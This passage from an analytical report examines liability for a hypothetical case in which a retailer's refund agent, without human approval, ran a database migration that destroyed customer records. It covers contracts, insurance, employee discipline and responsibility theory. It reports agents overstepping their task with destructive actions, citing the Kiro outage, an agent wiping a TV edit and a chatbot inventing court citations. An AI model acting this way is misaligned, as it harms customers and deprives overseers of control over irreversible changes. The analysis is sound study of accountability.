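| $2,000 to retrieve the photographs | Data protection law or contract | Contract or negligence, both uncertain | GDPR; perhaps a product claim against the vendor of a newer agent |
| $5,000 in lost café sales | Probably nothing | Probably nothing in most states | Depends on the country |

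The refund is simple because the retailer owes the money even if no one was careless, and an agent's involvement doesn't change that. A customer who paid by card may get the $80 back faster by disputing the charge than by suing.

Liability for the photographs is harder to settle. In England, data protection law may give the customer her best claim, but Whittaker notes that the taskforce left this subject out of its statement. She could also rely on the retailer's duty to provide its services with reasonable care, which it can't exclude from a consumer contract. In the EU, she could make a similar data protection claim under the GDPR, and the retailer would struggle to prove that it wasn't responsible because the postmortem listed five of the retailer's own failures.

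The outcome would be less predictable in an American court. Many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the retailer's terms may require her to use private arbitration. California's privacy law lets consumers sue over some stolen or exposed data, but the migration destroyed her photographs without exposing them. In a state such as Maryland, she could lose a negligence claim entirely if the jury found her even partly at fault for deleting her own copies, whereas an English court would only reduce her award.

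The café owner has the weakest claim. English and American courts are reluctant to compensate strangers for lost income if they suffered no injury or property damage, because one outage could lead to claims from thousands of businesses. French law is more open to such claims than German law, but he would still have to show that the outage directly caused his loss. He would face the same obstacles if a human database administrator had run the migration.

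## How do contracts and insurance split the loss?

The retailer's own loss of $600,000 is far larger than anything those three people could claim. It can try to recover some of the money from its vendors and its insurer, but what they owe depends mostly on terms the retailer accepted before the agent ran. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, expect contracts to be the most important legal framework for AI losses in most commercial settings. Even where the law lets a deployer claim a contribution from a developer, a contract between them can limit or block that claim.

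### The clauses that decide who pays

A *warranty* is a promise about the product that gives the customer a claim if the vendor breaks it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood on 23 November 2026, offer its services "as is" and promise almost nothing about how well they work. A retailer on those terms couldn't bring a claim just because the agent made a bad choice. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* did promise that the service would match its documentation in all important respects. That modest promise would help a customer whose agent ignored a documented setting.

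An *exclusion of indirect loss* removes whole kinds of damage from the claim. Paying engineers to restore the customer records would be a direct loss. Losing a business partner who heard about the outage would probably be an indirect one. Sales lost during the outage are harder to classify. Anthropic excludes indirect losses "including" lost revenue and data, so a customer might argue that these sales were a direct loss and still recoverable. AWS's customer agreement (2026), last updated on 1 June, lists lost revenue, the value of the customer's content and downtime as separate exclusions, which leaves much less room for that argument.

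A *liability cap* sets the most a vendor will pay. Anthropic's cap is the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and it applies even if Anthropic was negligent and the loss was foreseeable. Suppose the retailer's vendor uses the same cap and charges $5,000 a month. The vendor then pays at most $60,000 of the $600,000 loss, and the retailer bears the rest.

The cap is based only on fees already paid, so a customer has less protection early on. If the agent had run the migration after three monthly payments, the maximum would have been $15,000. For products still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the cap at $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less.

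The retailer may not get even $60,000. It would first have to show that the vendor broke the contract or was careless, and the vendor would reply that the retailer chose to give a support tool write access to customer records.

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the cost of a particular kind of claim, usually one brought by an outsider. If a programmer sued the retailer because the agent had copied her code, a vendor on Anthropic's terms would normally defend the case and pay. It would not cover a claim by the customer who lost her photographs, because the indemnity covers only intellectual property. AWS also requires customers to indemnify it against outsiders' claims about their use of its services, so if the photograph customer sued the host, the retailer might have to pay the host's legal costs too.

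Some vendors have added terms about agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions that agents take on their behalf, for oversight that suits the task, and for any payments. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, goes further. Under its *Terms of Service*, dated 19 October 2026 in the copy recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, customers agree to be "legally bound" by what an agent does for them. If they connect another company's agent, they also accept that it counts as an "electronic agent", a term from American law on electronic contracts, which allows software to make a binding deal without a person reviewing it.

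The electronic agent clause is mainly useful for purchases and bills. For a deleted database, the more important term is Vercel's statement that it isn't responsible for any loss from an agent's actions on the customer's behalf. A customer could still argue that an action nobody asked for was not on its behalf. With Vercel's own AI tools, the customer is bound only by actions "in accordance with your settings", so the customer would have a better case if an agent violated a setting. The refund agent didn't violate any, because no one had created a setting about migrations.

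Courts don't enforce every such term. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for American customers, doesn't let a company limit its liability for fraud or deliberate harm, but an agent running a bad migration isn't evidence of either. Large customers can negotiate better terms than the published ones, although a retailer that pays $5,000 a month may not have much leverage.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
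|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | As of 23 November 2026 | 13 November 2026; main agreement in force since January | 1 June 2026 |
| Cap | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees for the service at fault |
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property in output | Intellectual property |
| Who answers for an agent | The customer, for all activity on its account | The customer, for actions on its behalf | The customer, for all activity on its account, authorised or not |

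The OpenAI cap comes from ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an AI-written summary that no person checked. The summary is probably right about the cap, because the older version of the agreement contains the same one. AWS's rule on account activity has one exception, for harm caused by AWS's own breach of the agreement.

These competing companies offer nearly the same terms on the points that matter to the retailer, so it could change vendors and still bear about 90% of the loss.

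### Why shared responsibility fits badly

Cloud hosts have long used a "shared responsibility model", under which the host secures the data centres, the machines and the software that runs them, and the customer secures what it puts there, including its data, accounts and permissions. According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), many early customers had assumed that a host would safeguard their data simply because it was in the cloud. But AWS's agreement makes customers responsible for configuring its services properly and backing up their own content.

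The model works well when a fault belongs to one layer. The host has to deal with a failed disk, and the customer has to deal with an employee's weak password. The analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case argue in the SiliconANGLE article that agents don't fit this scheme because they spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers.

In the refund bug, the model chose a migration, the agent product sent it without human approval, and the host's database ran it because the credential was valid. Each part arguably worked as its maker had described. The danger came from the combination, but the retailer has a separate contract with each company, and none covers how the products behave together. If the agent's vendor buys the model from someone else, the retailer may have no contract with the model's developer. PocketOS was in a similar position, with Cursor,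 Anthropic and Railway each supplying one part.

Buying everything through one host doesn't solve this. Under its service terms dated 11 May, AWS (2026) offers Anthropic's Claude models in two ways. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for AI models, Claude is "third-party content", for which AWS gives no warranty. On a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, the customer uses Claude under Anthropic's own terms, although AWS handles the invoice. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the cloud platforms that sell its models. A retailer with a single monthly bill could therefore still have to work out which company to complain to, and each could plausibly refer it to the other.

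Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) presents its new AI clauses as a clarification of "shared responsibility". It lists four key responsibilities, all of which belong to the customer. Vercel provides activity logs and access settings, which give the customer some control, but the loss itself does not appear to be shared.

Vellante and Case want a new model that would limit an agent's powers, give someone the authority to halt it, preserve evidence of its actions and assign the cost of any damage. The retailer can largely do the first three itself, through its permissions, shutdown switch and logs. But it can't assign the cost without its vendors' agreement, and they currently say the customer pays.

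### Are the caps fair?

Vendors argue that they can't see or price what each customer lets an agent do. Two customers may each pay $5,000 a month, one for an agent that summarises tickets and the other for an agent that can overwrite its customer database. The second agent is far riskier because of the permissions its customer set. When companies use Claude through Bedrock or Google's equivalent, Anthropic generally can't access their systems on those platforms. Vercel adds that it can't tell afterwards which of an agent's actions the customer knew about.

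Vendors also face the risk that many customers will suffer losses at once. Suppose the retailer's vendor has 1,000 customers who each pay $60,000 a year, and a faulty update causes a $600,000 loss at 200 of them. Caps would limit what the vendor owes to $12 million, when it could otherwise owe $120 million, twice its annual revenue. A vendor that had to cover the larger sum would have to charge everyone much more, including customers who only want summaries. Anthropic's terms call the limits an "essential basis of the bargain", which means roughly that Anthropic would not have sold the service at this price without them.

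Customers can reply that they lack information too, since they can't see how a developer trained a model, what it changed in the last update, or whether the same failure has happened to other customers. The cap is also the same whether the vendor was careful or careless, which may weaken the vendor's incentive to spend money on safety.

Their best reply is that vendors already accept larger risks when they want to. AWS puts no cap on its indemnity for copyright and similar claims over the output of certain AI services, including paid versions of Kiro, and Anthropic's cap doesn't apply to its indemnities either. Those claims depend partly on what customers do with the output, which vendors can't know in advance, so vendors list exceptions, such as when the customer modified the output or switched off a filter. A vendor could do the same for agents by accepting a higher cap for harm that occurs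 even though the customer followed a published list of safe permissions.

The comparison isn't perfect, since a copyright claim often concerns the developer's own training data, while the harm from a migration depends on the customer's database. Still, it suggests that the difficulty of seeing what customers do is a reason for conditions and higher prices, but not necessarily for a cap of one year's fees. Hosts also have a weaker claim to this difficulty than model developers do. A host stores the permissions attached to each credential, so it can see that an agent is able to delete a database, even if it doesn't know what the database is worth.

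A fair contract would probably still leave most of the loss from the refund bug with the retailer, because the retailer approved the access and never practised restoring the table. The retailer could reasonably ask for a cap of, say, three years' fees for damaged data, which would raise the vendor's maximum liability to $180,000.

### What insurance covers

In the past, most insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they often covered a loss involving AI if they would have covered the same loss without it. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the American law firm Fenwick, reports that insurers are moving away from this approach. Some add an obvious exclusion, while others narrow a definition, which the customer may not notice until it makes a claim.

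*Cyber insurance* gives the retailer its best chance of cover. Fenwick considers it currently the most stable source of cover for AI risks. But insurers designed these policies mainly for break-ins, leaks and fraud, and the refund agent used a valid credential. The retailer would need a policy that also covers outages from its own mistakes, which insurers often call "system failure" cover. It should also check the waiting period, because many cyber policies pay for lost income only after an outage has lasted a certain number of hours. A 12-hour wait would rule out a nine-hour outage.

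*Professional liability insurance*, also called errors and omissions cover, pays when clients claim that a company's work or product failed. The agent's vendor may have such a policy and could use it to pay the retailer. Fenwick notes that some insurers now decline claims over AI output. The vendor would then have to pay the retailer from its own funds, which could be a problem for a small start-up.

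*General liability insurance* covers injuries to other people, damage to their property, and wrongs such as defamation in advertising. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sets out what each removes:

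| ISO form | What it excludes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

An agent that writes a migration script almost certainly counts as generative AI under the definition quoted in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, which covers any trained system that can create content or responses, including code. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) applies to harm "arising out of" such a system, a phrase that American courts often read broadly.

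Still, these exclusions would barely change the coverage for losses from the refund bug. General liability policies don't cover a company's own lost sales, and the standard American form doesn't treat electronic data as property that can be damaged. The exclusions would matter much more if an agent defamed a customer or caused a warehouse robot to hit a delivery driver.

Insurers have gone furthest in excluding AI from *directors' and officers' insurance*, which would matter if shareholders sued the retailer's managers over the outage. Fenwick describes "absolute" exclusions for any use of AI. The insurer Berkley has one for its directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability insurance, and it extends even to a company's policies and procedures on AI. A board would lose this cover even if it had supervised its agents carefully.

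Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly in most kinds of policy, although some might prefer to charge extra for the risk. No leading court case had yet tested the wording. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at ISO's parent company, Verisk, said he didn't know the number either. He argued that without exclusions, some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. That is plausible, but for a retailer that depends on agents, a policy with an exclusion might cover too little to be worth buying.

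Some insurers now sell policies for AI, though Fenwick says these products are at an early stage and few companies have them. Armilla, a start-up, began offering one through the Lloyd's of London insurance market in 2025. It pays for certain claims if an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. This suits a chatbot that becomes less accurate over time but is a poor fit for the refund agent, which ran the migration in 13 of 20 tests and may have been just as dangerous on the day the retailer bought it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with an audit against its own standard. An audit might have caught the refund agent's write access before the insurer agreed to cover the agent.

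### Who pays the $600,000

Suppose the retailer's insurance policy covers the loss above a *retention* of $100,000, the part the retailer must pay itself. If the vendor pays its full $60,000, the insurer pays $440,000 of the remaining $540,000. If an AI exclusion applies, the insurer pays nothing.

| | Vendor | Insurer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy covers the loss | $60,000 | $440,000 | $100,000 |
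| AI exclusion applies | $60,000 | $0 | $540,000 |
| Policy covers the loss, but the vendor owes nothing | $0 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| AI exclusion applies, and the vendor owes nothing | $0 | $0 | $600,000 |

If the customer has a good insurance policy, the vendor's cap matters mainly to the insurer. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but the contract's limits still apply, so it could recover no more than $60,000 from the vendor.

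If the retailer's insurance policy excludes losses caused by AI, the retailer has to argue to the vendor that the agent was at fault, but would like to argue to the insurer that badly chosen permissions caused the loss and AI was incidental. Amazon argued much the same after the Cost Explorer disruption. Both of the retailer's arguments can be partly true, since the postmortem found several causes. But the vendor and the insurer may each ask to see that postmortem, and each will quote the findings that help its own case.

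An exclusion added at the last renewal would have raised the retailer's share from $100,000 to $540,000 with no change to the agent. The head of support operations probably never sees the company's insurance policies, which someone in finance renews once a year. She should ask that person to get a written answer from the insurer on whether the policy covers damage by an agent with valid credentials, and wait for it before accepting the agent's permissions.

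## How much should the employee answer for?

If its insurance excludes AI, the retailer bears at least $540,000 of the loss, and somebody on the executive committee will ask what should happen to the support engineer. She started the run, and her name is on every step in the logs. The case against her usually starts from the principle, which few people dispute, that a named human must always answer for what an agent does.

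### The argument for a named human

The principle depends on an argument with several steps:

1. Someone should answer when an agent causes serious harm.
2. The agent can't answer for anything, so it has to be a human.
3. Unless the company names that human in advance, everyone involved can point to somebody else.
4. The named human had control over what the agent did.
5. So the named human can fairly answer for the harm.

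The first step is easy to accept, since customers deserve an explanation even when nobody was careless. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* supports the second, arguing that responsibility "attaches to those who delegate and design". But many people fit that description. The engineer delegated one ticket to the agent, the head of support operations delegated all such tickets, and the platform team designed the set-up that allowed migrations. The third step is a good practical reason to have an owner, but naming anyone, even the wrong person, would satisfy it.

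To control an action, a person normally has to know what is about to happen, be able to prevent it, and have time to do so. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of vendors' terms of service, found that the terms do not account for these conditions. They treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of what the user intended, so the user is responsible however much the agent did on its own. The study suggests recording responsibility separately for starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out the change and releasing it.

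In the refund bug, the engineer started the run. Nobody approved a plan, and the agent wrote the migration and ran it in production by itself. The engineer therefore controlled one of the four stages, and nothing went wrong at that stage. She had only seven minutes between her request and the migration. An article on AIhub calls this problem "execution velocity", meaning agents act faster than people can intervene.

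A defender of the argument can reply that she had control earlier. We blame a drunk driver for choosing to drink and drive, even if he was unable to steer. Similarly, anyone who gives work to an unpredictable agent might have to answer for the results. This reply is good when the person chose the agent and knew the danger, so it applies better to the head of support operations, who accepted the agent's permissions, than to an engineer whose employer gave her the agent and expected her to use it. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* describes a similar set-up behind what Amazon called user error. Kiro normally needed two people's approval, but Amazon's systems treated it as an extension of an engineer with broad permissions, so it needed none.

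In this argument, "answer" can also mean either explaining an event or being punished for it. A person can explain an event without having controlled it, as a new manager does when she accounts for her predecessor's mistakes, but it seems unfair to punish someone for what they couldn't prevent. The argument shows that the engineer should explain what she asked for and what she saw, and that the owner should explain the permissions, but not that the company may punish either of them just because their name is on a form.

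### Nobody, too many people, or the wrong person

Three ideas from philosophy and social science describe how responsibility can go astray, and people often treat them as one.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the *responsibility gap* in writing about machines that keep learning after they are built, so that their makers can no longer predict what they will do. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his description of cases where "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. According to *Instrumental Robots*, this is troubling because it seems that somebody ought to be responsible, yet the machine can't be, since it isn't a moral agent, and no human seems to be either.

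The political philosopher Dennis Thompson introduced the *problem of many hands*, which Bovens applied to organisations, in a 1980 article about public officials. Like Bovens, Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, but he also asked whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In his view, an official can't escape responsibility by saying that somebody else would have done the same.

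*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. In a *moral crumple zone*, people wrongly hold a human responsible for a system that the human barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense. Elish says it can arise by accident or on purpose.

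One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, a mistake that the panel's designers had made easy.

In a responsibility gap, a fair investigator would find nobody who had enough control, while in a problem of many hands they would find many people who each had some. A moral crumple zone is a mistake in assigning blame. It can follow from either of the other two, because a company that can't find the right person may blame the nearest one.

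The refund bug is mostly a problem of many hands. Nobody could have predicted the exact migration, which gives Matthias's idea some support, but several people decided to let the agent write to customer records, and they could have decided otherwise. If the retailer doesn't work out what each of them contributed, the engineer ends up in the crumple zone. A company can also blame an employee without naming one. Truthout describes how Microsoft attributed an apparent AI failure to an anonymous human error, which made human labour the "fall guy" for a machine.

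A framework in the journal *Digital Society* applies the worry to agents that work in many steps. According to SmarterArticles, it describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility drains away from one step of the workflow to the next. That describes well how a run can feel to the people around it. The ticket led to a code change, the code change seemed to need a migration, and no single step looked like a decision to put 40,000 records at risk. But small steps needn't remove responsibility, because the people who set the agent's limits were responsible for every step it could take.

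Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think crumple zones arise because human and machine contributions become impossible to separate. A user sets the goal and the AI chooses the means, often changing course along the way. They propose that the law stop trying to separate the contributions and make the enterprise pay without proof of fault. That would help the support engineer, because a customer's lawyer would no longer need to portray an employee as careless. But Mukherjee and Chang overstate how hard it is to separate the contributions when a company has good logs. The retailer's logs and postmortem separate the engineer's request from the agent's migration quite well.

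### Workers who explain decisions they didn't make

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) report what this position is like for the people in it. They interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each. All had used an AI system in their jobs for at least three months, and they demonstrated it during the interview. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance, and five in what the study calls management, which included two crew members at a chain where an AI system organised their shifts.

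The doctors were in the most comfortable position. Their software suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, but they made the decision and answered for it. In finance, an automated system approved or refused loans, and the staff had to tell customers the decision. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one banker said. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record".

The finance workers often had little information with which to explain decisions. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one of whom got a loan while the other didn't. All he could say was, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers described applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. The managers thought the system had missed something important, but they had few ways to add the context or change the result.

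Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry". It resembles the nominal responsibility that Nguyen and colleagues found, except that these workers became answerable because they were present, without anyone appointing them as owners.

The study is small, and each kind of role came mostly from one industry, so it can't separate the effect of the role from that of working in a bank. Lee and colleagues interviewed no customers, system designers or executives who had bought the systems. The loan and scheduling systems also did less than an agent that can edit code and run commands. But a larger field study had similar findings. SmarterArticles reports that Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and found that companies expected workers to justify AI decisions they hadn't made. If workers couldn't keep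 learning from the people they were explaining decisions to, having to explain them tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

At the retailer, support staff who had even less to do with the agent would have to do the explaining. They had never used it, but on the morning after the outage they would take calls from customers whose photographs were gone. The finance workers wanted explanations they could pass on, including what a customer could do next. The retailer could tell its staff plainly what had happened and let them issue refunds by hand.

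### What an employer can do in law

The support engineer's main legal risk is losing her job. In England, an employment tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed that an employee had committed misconduct, whether it had reasonable grounds for that belief after a reasonable investigation, and whether dismissal was a reasonable response. An employer that dismissed her on the second day, before anyone had written the postmortem, would struggle to pass that test. Most employees need two years' service before they can claim unfair dismissal, although the requirement is due to fall to six months in January 2027.

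German law also protects most employees from unfair dismissal after six months, except in very small firms, and an employer must usually give a warning before dismissing someone for misconduct. In California, employment is normally "at will", so the retailer could dismiss the engineer without a good reason, as long as its real reason wasn't illegal, such as discrimination or retaliation.

Employers can sometimes claim money from an employee as well. The leading English case is *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), in which a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company was vicariously liable, so its insurer compensated the father and then sued the son in the company's name. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three to two that the driver had broken an implied promise to take reasonable care and must repay the money.

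The decision was unpopular, and British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. But the agreement applies only to insurers, so an employer can still sue for its own losses. In 1981, a bank successfully sued a manager who had lent money carelessly. If an AI exclusion left the retailer with the loss, the agreement wouldn't protect the engineer. Such lawsuits are rare, largely because employees can't pay, and she couldn't pay $540,000.

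German courts limit what employees owe by how careless they were:

| Degree of fault | What the employee pays |
|---|---|
| Slight negligence | Nothing |
| Ordinary negligence | A share, depending on the risk of the job, the size of the loss, the employee's pay and whether the employer could have insured |
| Gross negligence | Usually everything, but courts can reduce it if the loss is far out of proportion to pay |
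| Intent | Everything |

The employer has to prove that the employee was at fault. The Federal Labour Court held in 2002 that the employer must also connect the fault to the damage, not only to the broken rule. An engineer who deliberately ignored a rule about credentials did not necessarily intend to destroy customer records. This is probably the fairest of the three systems, because it takes into account that the employer chose the risky work and profits from it.

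In California, by contrast, employers must reimburse employees for losses they incur in doing their jobs, and employees can't waive this right. If the photograph customer sued the engineer personally, the retailer would normally have to pay for her defence and any damages. The state allows an employer to claim against an employee for a "culpable degree of negligence", but employers can't deduct losses from wages because of a simple mistake.

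The owner faces different risks. The British regime that led to Carlos Abarca's fine covers only financial firms, so it wouldn't apply to the retailer's head of support operations. At a British bank, her equivalent could face a fine or a ban if she held a senior manager's post. A reckless decision that causes a bank to fail can be a crime. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, a court held in 2023 that corporate officers have a duty to watch for serious problems in their own areas. But shareholders who sue must show bad faith, such as deliberately ignoring warnings. An owner who made an honest mistake about an agent's permissions would probably not be liable to them.

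There are few public cases of a company disciplining someone over an agent's actions, and none of the companies in the six incidents described earlier appears to have announced any discipline. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season after someone gave it access to the production server. "Unsupervised" suggests that somebody should have been watching the agent, but the headline doesn't identify them. The lack of announcements is weak evidence that companies are lenient, because they usually keep discipline private and may pay departing employees not to discuss it.

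The clearer public cases involve chatbots. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had control that the support engineer lacked, because they could have looked the decisions up. They also stood by the decisions after the other side couldn't find them.

### Three versions of the support engineer

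A just culture punishes recklessness but not honest error, so the retailer needs a way to tell them apart. James Reason proposed a substitution test, in which managers consider whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture into American hospitals, added a category between honest error and recklessness. He thought managers should console people who make an honest error, coach those who take a risk without appreciating it, and punish those who knowingly disregard a serious danger.

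The size of the loss shouldn't affect how much the employee answers for. Conduct that deserves a warning when the migration damages four records also deserves a warning when the migration damages 40,000. The people who decide should include someone from another engineering team and exclude anyone who approved the agent's access.

*She followed the approved procedure.* This is what happened in the refund bug. The company let the agent handle that kind of ticket, and she described the task accurately. Almost any colleague would have done the same. The fair outcome is no discipline, no mark on her record and no effect on her pay. She should still contribute to the postmortem. The head of support operations and the people who granted the permissions answer for them to the executive committee.

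*She skipped a required review.* Suppose a payments developer must read the agent's plan before each run, but the screen has a "skip" button and the employee pressed it. The retailer should first find out whether the review was workable. If developers took two days to respond, and managers praised the support team for closing tickets within hours, most of her colleagues were probably skipping it too. It would then be fair to coach her and have a more serious conversation with the managers, who made the rule difficult to follow.

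If reviews took ten minutes and her colleagues waited for them, she deserves a written warning. Dismissal would be too harsh for a first offence. If the plan wouldn't have mentioned a migration, she still broke a rule, but that made no difference to the customer records, and the company shouldn't say that she caused the outage.

*The engineer lent the agent credentials she knew she wasn't allowed to share.* Suppose the agent's own account couldn't write to customer records, but the engineer's could, because she sometimes corrects addresses. When the agent got stuck, she gave it her password, although her training had told her never to do this. In this case she controlled the decisive permission. She also made the investigation harder, because the database log would show only her name.

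The fair outcome is serious discipline. For a first offence that she reported promptly, this could be a final written warning and the loss of her access to production. If she had been warned for doing it before, or tried to hide it, the retailer could fairly dismiss her. The answer would change if her manager had told her to do it, or if lending passwords was normal on her team. NIST describes the practice as common, so the retailer should check whether her colleagues did it too before treating her as an exception. Even in this version, somebody has to explain why a support engineer's account could alter 40,000 records at once.

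| Version | England and Wales | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the procedure | No claim for money; dismissal probably unfair | No claim; dismissal very hard to justify | No claim; dismissal usually still legal |
| Skipped the review | A claim is possible but unlikely; dismissal risky for the employer | Perhaps a share of the loss; a warning before any dismissal | A claim is unlikely; dismissal usually legal |
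| Lent forbidden credentials | A claim is possible; dismissal may well be fair | Possibly a large share, reduced in light of her pay | A claim would need serious negligence; dismissal usually legal |

The table assumes that the engineer has worked at the retailer long enough to be protected. The law is furthest from the fair outcome in California, where the retailer could dismiss her even if she had done everything it asked. A company that wants people to report problems with agents should therefore set its own written limits on discipline.

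### Does excusing operators invite carelessness?

There is a reasonable case for being stricter, because an operator who benefits from the agent's speed but never faces consequences for its mistakes has less reason to watch it. Colleagues who take the time to check may also feel foolish. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore quoted by SmarterArticles, described the danger this way: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged."

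Wiles and her colleagues found some support for this concern in an experiment where people caught fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an "AI employee". If people relax when they can blame a machine, they might relax further when the company promises not to blame them. But the experiment was about how companies present agents, and a company can hold staff responsible for reviewing an agent's work without calling the agent a colleague or threatening anyone's job.

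The threat of punishment can improve only conduct that a person can change. In the first version, the engineer could have protected herself by refusing to use the agent, by watching every run so closely that she lost most of the time it saved, or by saying less afterwards. The retailer wants none of these. In the other two versions she had a better choice, and the just culture test doesn't excuse her for ignoring it.

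The stricter view is right that an operator who approves a migration without reading it has failed to do something she could have done, and that this will happen more often if the company never objects. The retailer should tell her that reading requests is part of her job, and send her few enough to avoid consent fatigue.

### What a fair owner's role includes

The head of support operations is in a stronger position than the engineer, but she could also end up in the crumple zone if the company gives her little more than the title. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give the people who oversee them "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but the requirement is sensible for any agent that can damage customer records.

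An employee who owns an agent needs time for it, so this work has to replace some of her other work. Reading logs, reviewing permissions and practising a shutdown might take several hours a week for one agent. If she owns twenty, the company should expect her to know very little about most of them.

The employee needs information she can understand without being a database administrator. This includes a current list of everything the agent can change, prompt notice when the vendor updates the model, and reports of near misses as well as accidents. A technical adviser should be able to tell her what a permission allows in practice. If another team hides a problem from her, that team should answer for the consequences.

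She needs the authority to stop the agent and the switch that the postmortem called for. She should be able to use the switch when she only suspects a problem, because the migration may have finished by the time she has proof.

Finally, she needs protection when she uses that authority. People notice the unanswered tickets and lost sales when she stops an agent, but they don't see the accident she prevented. In the study by Lee and colleagues, a recruiting director said that once the AI has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." An owner who halts a popular agent will feel similar pressure, and employment law often won't protect her.

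The retailer could promise in writing not to penalize anyone for stopping an agent in good faith, even if the alarm was false. It could also leave sales lost during the shutdown out of her department's targets, since the promise means little if her bonus falls anyway. She should get these terms before accepting the role, and decline it if the company refuses. In that case, the agent should stay off until somebody has the power to own it.

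## Does liability make oversight better or worse?

An owner with enough authority can stop the agent, but somebody has to pay for the checks that show when she should. Many lawyers and economists expect liability to motivate companies to pay for them, since a company that must pay for harm should be willing to spend on preventing it. The theory is simplest when one company controls the whole risk. With the refund agent, though, the vendor and the retailer could each have prevented the loss, and the checking would have fallen to a developer with other work to do.

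### Two companies that can each take care

The economists John Brown and Steven Shavell developed the standard model of this problem from the 1970s onwards. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) sets the goal as minimising x + y + p(x, y)h. Here x and y are what the two parties spend on "care", meaning anything that makes an accident less likely, h is the size of the loss, and p(x, y) is its probability, which falls as either party spends more. Because care is itself a cost, a company can take too much of it as well as too little.

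Suppose a $600,000 loss like the one from the refund bug has a 20% chance of happening in any year if nobody tries to prevent it. The retailer can have its developers review the agent's riskier changes for $30,000 a year. The vendor can add a safeguard, such as blocking unapproved migrations, for $10,000 a year.

| Who takes care | Yearly chance of loss | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
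| Nobody | 20% | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Vendor only | 14% | $84,000 | $10,000 | $94,000 |
| Retailer only | 8% | $48,000 | $30,000 | $78,000 |
| Both | 5% | $30,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |

The review reduces expected losses by $72,000, and adding the safeguard then reduces them by another $18,000. Each saves more than it costs, so the two companies together do best if both act.

Suppose the vendor's contract caps its liability at $60,000 and, generously, assume it pays the full cap after every loss. With the review in place, the safeguard cuts the chance of a loss by three percentage points. That saves the vendor only $1,800 on average, so it doesn't build the safeguard. The retailer bears the other $540,000 of each loss and still has good reason to review. The total cost is $78,000, or $8,000 more than necessary.

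Raising the vendor's share of losses can make a loss more likely. If the vendor bore 70% of every loss, it would build the safeguard, but the retailer would drop the review. The review costs $30,000 and would save the retailer only 30% of $72,000, or $21,600, and even less once the safeguard existed. With the safeguard but no review, the yearly chance of a loss would be 14%, compared with 8% under the cap.

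With these figures, no fixed split of losses makes it worthwhile for both parties to take precautions. Building the safeguard alongside a review is worthwhile for the vendor only if it bears at least 56% of a loss, and doing a review alongside the safeguard is worthwhile for the retailer only if it bears at least 56%. If they split losses evenly, each would act only if the other didn't. Different figures might allow a split that works, but whenever two parties share a loss, each pays the full cost of its own care and gets only part of the benefit.

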